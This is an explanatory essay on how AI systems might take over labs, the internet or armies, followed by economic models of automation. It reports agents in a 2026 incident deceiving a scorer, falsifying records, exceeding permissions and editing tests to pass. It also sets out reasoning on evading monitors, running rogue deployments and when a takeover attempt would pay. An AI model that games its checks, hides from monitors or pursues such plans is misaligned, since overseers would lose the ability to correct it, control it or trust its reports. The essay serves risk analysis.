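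Chin and colleagues summarise Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, which fit these routes fairly well. A seizure would lead to domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people. Even without any hostile act, delegation could lead to disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the main part in deciding the future. Either route could lead to incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want.

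Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use AI to work out how to make very powerful AI safe. A company that delegates this work keeps the legal right to take it back, but can do so in practice only if it still has people who can do the work. If an AI system has chosen a lab's experiments for two years and the staff who used to choose them have left, taking the job back could mean stopping research for months.

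A lab could delegate work to an AI system that has no agency or goals and still become unable to function without it, just as a bank can depend on its payment software. This would be a serious weakness, but delegation becomes a step towards takeover only if the system also has aims that conflict with those of the people relying on it.

### Magma and Alex

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how delegating work to an AI could end with the AI seizing control. It imagines a company called Magma and its model, Alex, which looks at a computer screen and types, as an office worker does. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer, and finally to earn rewards on a huge variety of tasks, many of them scored by human raters.

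The story rests on three assumptions. Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, this kind of training is enough to produce an AI scientist, and Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. Cotra did not claim that Magma's haste or its limited precautions were realistic. She wanted to know what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and concluded that one would be more likely than not. The argument runs:

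1. Training on very varied tasks makes Alex a skilled planner that understands its raters and knows that it is in training.
2. Raters sometimes give a higher score for deceiving them than for being honest, so training favours deceiving them when it pays.
3. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, and they change the world faster than people can follow.
4. Once people can no longer understand or stop the copies, seizing control serves Alex better than continuing to obey.

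Raters accidentally reward deception because they have false beliefs and blind spots. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet about it.

Better raters would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose honesty earns the top score in 990 out of 1,000 training situations, and a lie earns more in the other ten. A model that lies only in those ten will outscore one that is always honest. If Magma finds and corrects nine of them, the dishonest model still has a small advantage. If it corrects all ten, the two models score the same, and training does not favor the honest one. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty is a simpler strategy, so training would find it first. She is not persuaded, and thinks it is risky to rely on training having exactly the bias we want.

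After deployment, Magma's staff can follow Alex's work about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a speeded-up film of the next three centuries. They can't judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for crude signs of success, such as rising profits. By now Magma has delegated most of its research to Alex, which can get a higher reward by taking over whatever determines its rewards than by doing good work.

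To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Alex gets 80 per cent of the maximum reward by obeying, all of it after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected reward than obeying if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. If Magma punishes a failed attempt with minus nine times the maximum reward, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. Punishment makes attempts rarer, but the attempts that remain are the ones most likely to work. Cotra makes this point without the numbers, writing that punishing early attempts would probably teach Alex patience.

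Alex might instead have turned out kind, or have moral objections to seizing power. Cotra answers that a kind Alex would also have had to deceive its raters to keep its scores up, so training could not have distinguished it from an Alex with quite different goals. She answers the point about moral objections by saying that people under the absolute control of a group that did not share their values might rebel without being psychopaths. These replies make it hard to rely on Alex's good character, but they don't show that Alex would have a goal worth rebelling for.

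The step from deception to takeover is harder to defend. Alex's training rewards it only up to the end of each task, and a model that cared only about the current task would have no use for power it gained afterward. The argument therefore holds only if Alex has acquired longer-term aims or its tasks last long enough for it to benefit from a takeover before they end. Cotra assumes that Magma deliberately trains Alex for long-term planning, which makes this more likely, but Alex could be able to plan a year ahead without having aims that extend that far.

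The argument applies well to OmegaStar, because flattery or a comforting lie could easily keep people chatting longer than honesty would. It also applies to the GPT-7 bureaucracies, which the search keeps only if they impress evaluators.

In the July attack, the agents at OpenAI went to great lengths to fool an imagined scorer, much as Cotra expected of Alex. But they hardly thought about people at all, which counts against the part of the story in which Alex pays close attention to how it looks to people.

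### Rogue deployments

A model could also begin to escape control long before anyone had delegated a whole lab to it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" in 2024 for running a model without the safety measures its developer normally applies. This covers a thief running a stolen model as well as a model running itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents in the July attack broke many rules, but they do not clearly fit METR's definition because OpenAI had started them.

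A rogue deployment can be internal, running on the company's own computers, or external, running somewhere else. Redwood Research suspects that internal deployments are harder to prevent, because agents that do AI research may need access to the model and a lot of computing power. Internal deployments are easier to stop, though, since the company can shut down the whole data centre if it has to. They can use anything from a few processors for an hour to most of a data centre.

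Redwood Research worries about rogue deployments because starting one might take very few actions, while gaining power over the world would take a great many. Suppose monitoring has a 1 per cent chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. A plan with five such actions escapes notice 95 per cent of the time, but one with 500 escapes less than 1 per cent of the time. If the first five actions get the AI somewhere without monitoring, the other 495 no longer carry that risk. The start of a rogue deployment is therefore the most important thing for a company to prevent.

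METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment in February and March 2026. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them robust against efforts to find and remove them. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also withheld some unflattering claims that it thought were weakly supported and not very relevant.

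### Cotra's argument after the July attack

By late August 2026 Cotra had a new account of how AI systems could take over a lab. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she described the attack as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her argument has four steps:

1. Agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They draw in later, more capable models as the company produces them.
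3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI agents, including work on AI itself.
4. The rogue group gains effective control of the company and of the models it develops.

After that, she thinks, governments and armies might depend on the company's models so heavily that the group could seize physical power too.

Taking control of an AI company combines the two routes, seizure and delegation. The AI first seizes a small foothold, perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents using computing power that nobody misses. Most of the growth then comes from delegation, because the company keeps buying computers, training better models and giving them more to do. Unlike the 2022 story, this scenario doesn't require people to have lost track of what is happening across the whole world before the trouble starts.

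Cotra's "more than 50%" is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour had moved towards a takeover, not a probability. She was measuring from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days and tried to falsify their records. She thought another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going. The distance to a takeover can't be measured precisely, and the second half could be much harder than the first.

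She also wrote that agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. The forecast covers only the ability to start a lasting rogue deployment, but some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, and on 30 August she expanded the post to explain the steps. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview she added that a dramatic improvement in security could change the forecast, and that she lacked the expertise and inside knowledge to say exactly how hard it would be.

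### Where the argument could fail

A lasting deployment seems to need agents with lasting goals, but the agents in July had a temporary goal, which was to pass a test, and each stopped when its run ended. Cotra replies that a group of agents can outlast its members. Agents with an impossible task might start others whose only job was to help them cheat. Groups that were better at sustaining themselves would survive longer, and their notes and habits would shape later agents. This could happen in principle, but the agents in July did not have the permissions to try it. Cotra's argument also doesn't explain why a group set up to cheat on one test would keep working after the test was over. Some of its members would have to start treating survival as their job, and we have not seen that happen.

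Copies might also work against one another. Agents with different tasks would compete for the same computers, and a single informer is enough to expose a conspiracy. Clark (2026), however, concludes from the July attack in *Import AI 471* that AI systems cooperate much better than people do. He points to their "enlightened self-sacrifice", though most of the agents that gave up their runs believed they would fail anyway.

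The absence of informers is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one in 200 chance of doing so, the chance that none would try was about 0.2 per cent. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to inform, or their choices were not independent. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suspects they were not independent. The agents ran mostly on one model with nearly the same instructions, so he compares them to one person making the same decision many times.

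Copies of an AI system don't automatically cooperate, however. As Cotra says, developers can train copies to compete, as they do with game-playing systems, and OmegaStar would probably have learned from playing against itself. The agents in July also had the same kind of task, and we don't know how they would have behaved if one agent's success had meant another's failure. Patel suggests having models from different developers monitor one another, since they would be less likely to make the same choice. Cotra doubts that freely available models could monitor the leading labs' systems, because they would be much less intelligent than those systems.

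People might discover the deployment. OpenAI discovered agents on 19 July, soon after they had gained administrator access to the computer cluster they were running on, and quickly shut them down. Cotra thinks the agents were easy to notice because they had not considered that people might be watching. She thinks this was probably due to their particular situation, and that they might have tried just as hard to fool people if they had read that people, rather than an automated scorer, would check their work.

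Cotra also expects discovery to get harder as companies delegate more. AI agents already make many careless mistakes, so a misleading report would not stand out, and staff would be relying on other agents to read the records. This is a good reason to doubt that people would notice quickly, but it is less convincing over a long period, because a hidden group that keeps growing has to keep acting, and one clear mistake could expose it. She accepts that more time would give people more chances to notice, but does not think it would necessarily be enough.

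The strongest objection to the idea that a small foothold inside a lab must grow is that a company that found a rogue deployment could cut off its power or its access. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi cites a reporter in Washington who quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the model behind the attack had been permanently deactivated. But agents running on a different model had already found the old message board on 19 July and continued the earlier agents' work, so switching off one model did not remove what it had left behind. Shutting down everything would be more reliable but far more disruptive, and the disruption would grow with every job the company delegates. Today, a lab could close a data centre for a week to stop a few hundred rogue agents. That would be much harder once the same computers ran its customers' businesses, and the lab could not shut down a copy running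 somewhere else.

Finally, companies may learn from incidents like this one and stop the process at an early stage. Cotra agrees that they could, but she fears they will learn the wrong lesson, because the easiest response is to punish the behaviour they catch. If a monitor catches nine cheating agents out of ten and the company removes those nine from the training data, training then rewards the one that fooled the monitor. She recommends removing the impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and keeping the tools that detect bad behaviour separate from the rewards used in training. She also regrets that the model was retired, because researchers can no longer test why it behaved as it did.

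The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. The investigators would try to find out what motives led to the behaviour and how training had produced them. This would help only with incidents that someone notices. The July attack was hard to overlook because it had an outside victim, Hugging Face. Agents that stayed on their own company's computers would have no outside victim, which is why Cotra thinks the July attack may have been the clearest warning we ever get.

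## From one company to power over states

An AI system that controlled an AI company would have computers, money and some of the best models in the world, but it would still depend on a state. The company's data centres stand on a country's land and draw electricity from its grid. Courts can freeze the company's accounts, and police can enter its buildings. The state keeps hard power, the ability to compel people by physical force, no matter who runs the company.

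A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how much more power a state has than an AI company. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, the Trump administration pushed Anthropic to remove the limits that kept Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude out of all military systems. An AI system that had secretly taken over Anthropic could have faced the same order. The claim that an AI system could gain hard power therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that it could take over a lab.

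### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argued in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would want to, and asks readers to assume that AI systems with human-like skills all coordinate against us. The argument then depends on how many of these systems there could be.

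Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can run a great many copies afterwards. Karnofsky imagines a model that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Using estimates from Cotra's forecasting model, he calculates that the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. With round numbers, if training takes 10^30 FLOP and a copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, one copy uses about 3 x 10^21 FLOP in a year, and the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for that long.

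We can do a similar calculation for Kokotajlo's imagined GPT-7. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the compute used for training could generate three times as many tokens as there were in the training data. For GPT-7 that is 3 x 10^17 tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, produces about 3.2 x 10^8 tokens a year, so the same compute could run about 950 million copies for a year. For GPT-3, the calculation gives only about 2,900. The number of copies depends heavily on the amount of training data, so Karnofsky's figure does not apply to every capable model. It isn't an upper limit either, because a company may own many more computers than it used for one training run.

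Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could earn money, buy more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. But they would need people or robots to build anything physical, such as a missile factory, even if they could design it in an afternoon. They would also stop working as soon as someone switched off their servers.

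Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers without being shut down. They might use deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent the buildings in their own names. They might secretly use a company's servers for themselves while faking signs of ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. They could use this base to make money, build factories and develop weapons until other countries hesitated to attack them. Until then they would mostly behave well, as people often do before a revolution. Karnofsky doubts that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, because he assumes they are all willing to coordinate.

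The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If even a tenth of the copies stayed loyal to people, tens of millions of skilled workers would be searching for the headquarters. The copies would also need some way to reach an agreement, and people might be able to read their messages. The board that OpenAI's agents used to cooperate in July 2026 also gave investigators a record of what they had done.

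### Taking over the internet

AI systems might not need their own data center if they could run on other people's computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Amodei, 2026). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that follow an attacker's orders. Amodei did not predict that a swarm would do this, but he used the possibility to argue that AI companies should slow down.

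Many security specialists were sceptical. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks a complete takeover would be nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Damage on that scale has happened before. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

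Dhamani and Madduluri could both be right. Exploiting a few weak points may be enough to disrupt much of the internet for a day, but controlling it would mean holding on to millions of machines while their owners tried to get them back.

Running the swarm would also be expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run once they have hijacked their devices, but an AI swarm needs a model and computers to run it on. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, and if the swarm uses a freely available model, someone has to pay for the computing.

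John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that very few places in the world could host the smartest current models. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so a hijacked laptop with 16 gigabytes could hold less than a sixtieth of it. More than sixty laptops could in principle share the model, but they would have to pass data to one another over home internet connections for every token.

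However, a swarm could run in one data centre and send orders to small programs on millions of hijacked devices. People would then have to find that data centre and switch it off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks they might fail. An AI could rent computers from a cloud provider, or hide among the programs of a cloud customer who doesn't know it is there.

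Thickstun said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves to other systems. Clark describes research on an AI agent that acts as a worm, a program that spreads through a network by copying itself. This partly addresses Thickstun's doubt, but an agent small enough to spread widely may be much less capable than the models Amodei had in mind.

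Critics also disagreed about how much to infer from the July attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security of OpenAI's test environment "extremely lax". Escaping a badly guarded environment is weak evidence that a system could defeat good defences. But much of the internet is badly guarded too, and Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

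An AI that controlled the internet could steal money and secrets, blackmail people, and interrupt banking, transport, water and electricity. That control would not let it occupy a city or stop soldiers from entering a data centre. A swarm that brought down power grids would risk cutting off its own electricity. Most likely, people would lose control of a great deal without any AI system gaining control of a state.

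### Three routes to an army

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that escaping and hacking agents are a serious concern, but doubts that they are an early stage of a military takeover. Jake Steckler is a former company commander in the US military. He argues that an AI would have to want to seize hard power and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and that people would have to be careless enough to let it. He sees three routes, which an AI could combine:

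- It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
- It could build its own weapons, in factories that it had built or hijacked, or by persuading people to make them.
- It could get armed forces to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared to fight.

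The United States has more than two million troops, and about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. Most of the troops' equipment is kept behind locks, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was personally responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Pilots still fly most of the drones described as "AI-enabled", and these drones use narrow AI rather than the general models that companies like OpenAI build. People have to switch small drones on by hand and load larger ones onto catapults.

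Before an AI could seize the arsenal, the military would have to replace much of it with machines that do not need people. Steckler expects this to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. He thinks any single obstacle could be overcome, but that together they make the worst scenarios improbable, and that people would grow more alert to the danger in the meantime.

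Building new weapons would take time as well. Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 robots that can build more robots. Their number would have to double ten times to reach a million, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. Either way, they would need metal, motors, chips and electricity, and an army that noticed a hostile factory could bomb it before it was finished. The AI would do better to make the factory look like an ordinary business. If its robots were useful, customers would pay for the expansion, and few people would have a reason to object.

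Steckler also worries that dramatic takeover stories will put off the officials who most need to listen. He argues that badly controlled AI in armed forces is already dangerous, and that many of the remedies would also make a takeover less likely.

His objection is strongest against a sudden seizure of today's weapons. It is weaker against the third route, because the people who operate offline equipment still act on the orders and information they receive. Even if a swarm cannot start a helicopter itself, it can get a crew to fly one by sending them a false report.

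### What armies are handing over

Omar Khursheed and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in August 2026 that armies are handing AI the capabilities it would need to take over. If so, an AI would have to seize much less. In November 2023 the US deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, said in a speech that there was "always a human responsible for the use of force" (quoted in the US Army War College's War Room, 2026). In 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to several developers of language models for chatbots to help officers with administration. The technology has since been moving into command-and-control decisions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in 2025 an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses.

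Slow procurement does not slow this kind of change much, because an officer can start using a chatbot without anyone replacing a helicopter. The AI gains influence over plans and information, and the people who control the weapons may act on both.

*The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) cites a CNN report about an AI-assisted intelligence report which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military scrambled to intercept the ship, but the AI had made the information up. Planes were apparently already in the air, preparing to attack, when human intelligence staff found the mistake.

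People have caught such errors before. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning on, which would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov did not pass it on because, according to Rodriguez, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

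Both of these false alarms were accidents. A system trying to deceive Petrov would have reported a more believable number of missiles. Human checks also work less well if the same AI model writes the intelligence report, drafts the plan and reviews both, because the staff then have nothing independent to compare them with.

Even so, starting a fight with false information is much easier than ruling a country with it. An AI that tricked an air force into attacking a ship would not command that air force once the officers learned what had happened. To keep control, it would have to hide the deception for years or find officers who would obey it knowingly. Control of one country's forces also might not be enough to compel another country. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that American air power failed in the war on Iran even with help from AI.

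### Doing without people

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI could not safely get rid of people until it had robots to keep it supplied with electricity and chips. Power stations need fuel and repairs, chips wear out, and a chip factory depends on a long chain of other factories. An AI that killed everyone with a virus today would soon lose its electricity.

They disagree about how many robots would be enough. One view is that a few could scavenge parts from what people left behind and build more, since rooftop solar panels last for 25 years or longer. The opposing view is that each generation of improvised robots would be clumsier than the last, and all would break down long before they could make a chip. Starting with thousands of working robots would improve the odds, so an AI would have reason to wait while people built them for commercial purposes.

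This argument gives more reason to doubt extermination than to doubt takeover, since human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. An AI could pay people to run its power stations, and most of them might never learn who they were ultimately working for. Their labour would give them power over the AI only if they knew they were working for it and could agree to stop.

### When an attempt would pay

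These obstacles affect whether an AI would try to take over, as well as whether it would succeed. Joseph Carlsmith, who defined APS systems, has set out the conditions under which a rational AI would try. It would have to be able to carry out long plans, include takeover among the plans it considered, and care about results far enough in the future. It would also have to expect a better result from an attempt than from the best alternative.

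If hard power takes years to acquire, fewer AI systems would have a reason to seek it, because they would have to care about results that far away. An AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes ten years. The agents in the July attack mostly wanted to pass a test, so they would have had no reason to wait years for the US military to replace its helicopters.

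The last condition depends on the value of success (S), the value of failure (F), the value of the best alternative to a takeover (B) and the chance of success (p). An attempt pays if:

pS + (1 - p)F > B

If success is worth 100, an attempt pays only when obeying is worth less than these amounts:

| Chance of success | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth -100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 99.8 |
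| 90% | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | -80 |

When success is almost certain, nearly any AI that wants a little more than it already has would try to take over, and the consequences of failure hardly matter. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on this case, because they assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. At even odds, an AI that gets 60 from obeying would not try, whichever column applies. At those odds, developers have some influence over the outcome, because they can make obeying more rewarding or failure worse for the AI.

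An AI might also object to some of the steps, such as lying or harming people, and Carlsmith counts this as a reason it might not try to take power. An AI with many routes to power can pick one that avoids whatever it objects to. But if every route involves hacking a data centre and lying to the people who run it, even a moderate objection to lying might stop it.

A low chance of success is less reassuring if the AI has little to lose. A model that expects its developers to retrain it with different goals next week might value obeying at only 5. A 10 per cent chance of success would then be worth taking if failure carried no penalty. An AI can also overestimate its chances and make an attempt that fails but still kills people.

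The obstacles to a military takeover would do little to deter an AI from taking smaller steps. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with AI systems that sought only somewhat more freedom or resources. An AI with almost no chance of defeating an army might still have a good chance of getting a few thousand unmonitored processors, and it could then decide what to do next.

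## Automating large parts of the economy

An AI system could transform the world without taking it over if businesses paid it to do most of their work. Kokotajlo expected this of OmegaStar and GPT-7, but his reader could not see how it would happen. Part of the difficulty is that "automate" can apply to a task, a job or a whole sector.

### From a task to a sector

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance as a single performance of that task. AI automates an instance if it does all the work, and augments it if it helps a person do the work faster. A law firm might automate its routine contract reviews and leave the difficult ones to people.

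A job is a set of tasks that one person does, and AI has automated it when the employer no longer needs anyone in that position. A lawyer who reviews contracts also meets clients, negotiates and answers for mistakes. If reviewing contracts takes up 40 per cent of the lawyers' time and AI takes it over, a firm of ten lawyers could manage with six, but it would still need those six for the other tasks.

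A sector includes everything needed to get a product to its customers, and AI has automated a sector when its output can grow without more people. Even if AI did every lawyer's job, the legal sector would not be automated, because cases would still wait for a judge and a free courtroom.

When AI does the most visible part of a job, people can easily overlook the human part. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues point out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google's staff had also built tools to restart agents that got stuck, and had repeated the project because agents in an earlier run appeared to cheat. The agents wrote the code, but we don't know how much human work went into telling them what to write.

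### The bottleneck formula

Suppose it takes an hour to make something, and AI makes a share s of the work k times faster. That share now takes s/k of an hour, and the rest still takes 1 - s. The whole process therefore becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 - s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does 90 per cent of an hour of work ten times faster, 6 minutes of unchanged work and 5.4 minutes of faster work remain, so the whole job is about 5.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 6 minutes, so the job can't get more than ten times faster.

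| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, making it faster adds little, and the large gains come from automating the tasks it still can't do. Checking the work can be one of these tasks, as it was in Epoch AI's trials of real office work.

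The formula assumes that people use the time they save to make more. One person who does every part of a job can start on the next item, but in an economy different people do different parts. If AI replaces ninety clerks and the product also needs ten electricians, the firm will save the clerks' wages, but output won't rise until there are more electricians.

The effect of automation also depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. A company can replace a business trip with a video call, but a hospital with better paperwork still needs nurses. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, people use about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit how much the rest can add to output.

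Suppose AI multiplies the amount of work done on 90 per cent of tasks by k, while the amount done on the rest stays the same. In the standard formula, total output grows by a factor of (0.9 k^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ - 1)/σ. When σ is 1, the factor becomes k^0.9.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much work on 90% of tasks | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
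| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 501 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 816 |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which gives exactly the bottleneck formula, and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. The choice of elasticity hardly matters for a modest improvement in AI, but for an enormous one, such as the jump to GPT-7, it makes the difference between a tenfold gain and a several-hundredfold one.

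### Two kinds of economic model

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would raise productivity. Under this theorem, an economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of work that a technology affects multiplied by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by a little over 14 per cent, which gives a productivity gain of just under 0.7 per cent over the whole decade.

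Korinek and colleagues, who published their paper through The Anthropic Institute, use a similar multiplication to compare very different expectations. The gain in productivity is roughly 0.6 × m × d × a. Labour's share of income is 0.6, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the share of their instances that people actually do with AI, and a is the saving on each one, as a natural logarithm. (A value of 0.30 means about 26 per cent cheaper.) Their three scenarios for 2030 are:

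| Scenario | Tasks affected | Instances done with AI | Saving on each | Productivity gain, by the formula | GDP gain, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% | 32% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more computers and other equipment. The modest scenario gives nearly the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

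Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives much faster growth. In this model, investment buys computing power, which is used both to train AI systems that can do more tasks and to run more "digital workers" to do them. Some of the extra output then pays for more computing power. During automation, the world economy grows by 6 to 60 per cent a year, which is 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent.

The model in *GATE* (2025) also has bottlenecks, because it treats tasks as complements. Users choose between two extreme assumptions, either that people who lose their work to AI move freely to the remaining tasks or that they never work again. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limit on the total amount of work is ten times today's level if nobody moves. It is a hundred times today's level if everybody moves, because ten times as many people then do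 the remaining tasks.

The two kinds of model differ in how much of the work AI can eventually do. In Acemoglu's model, AI changes 4.6 per cent of tasks and leaves the rest as they are. Epoch AI assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, so the unautomated share shrinks towards zero and the limit on growth disappears. Growth in GATE speeds up most towards the end because moving from 98 to 99 per cent automation doubles the limit, while moving from 8 to 9 per cent barely changes it.

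Neither model can predict what GPT-7 would do to the economy. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years of AI with fairly limited uses, and his formula works best for small changes. GATE assumes that enough computing automates everything, which is what Kokotajlo's reader wanted him to explain. Epoch AI acknowledges that software would need equipment such as robots to replace people in many tasks, and advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions.

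Some of those results are hard to believe. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode, reports that the default settings give world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, under the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about half of the $50 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. The reasoning is that AI could eventually take over most of that work, so automating it sooner is worth a great deal. This reasoning depends on the assumption that AI can do all the work.

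*On Not Feeling the AGI* gives a different argument for slower growth. Farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap as farmers became more productive. The price of computing has fallen by more than 30 per cent a year, yet people still spend much of their income on things that have improved slowly, such as repairs, medical treatment and travel. If AI makes legal advice almost free, legal advice may become a tiny part of the economy, and making it even cheaper would add almost nothing to GDP.

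RAND, a research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can fully replace them. The economy grew faster in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, which would make it twice as large as in the first after about two decades. RAND calls the estimate an upper bound because it assumes that companies can deploy such AI safely.

### The case for slow adoption

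*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They point out that a better model has no economic effect until companies have built products with it, customers have started to use them, and organisations have changed how they work.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners got the full benefit only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

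Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. But when hospitals used the tool, it missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI has to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them crash thousands of times.

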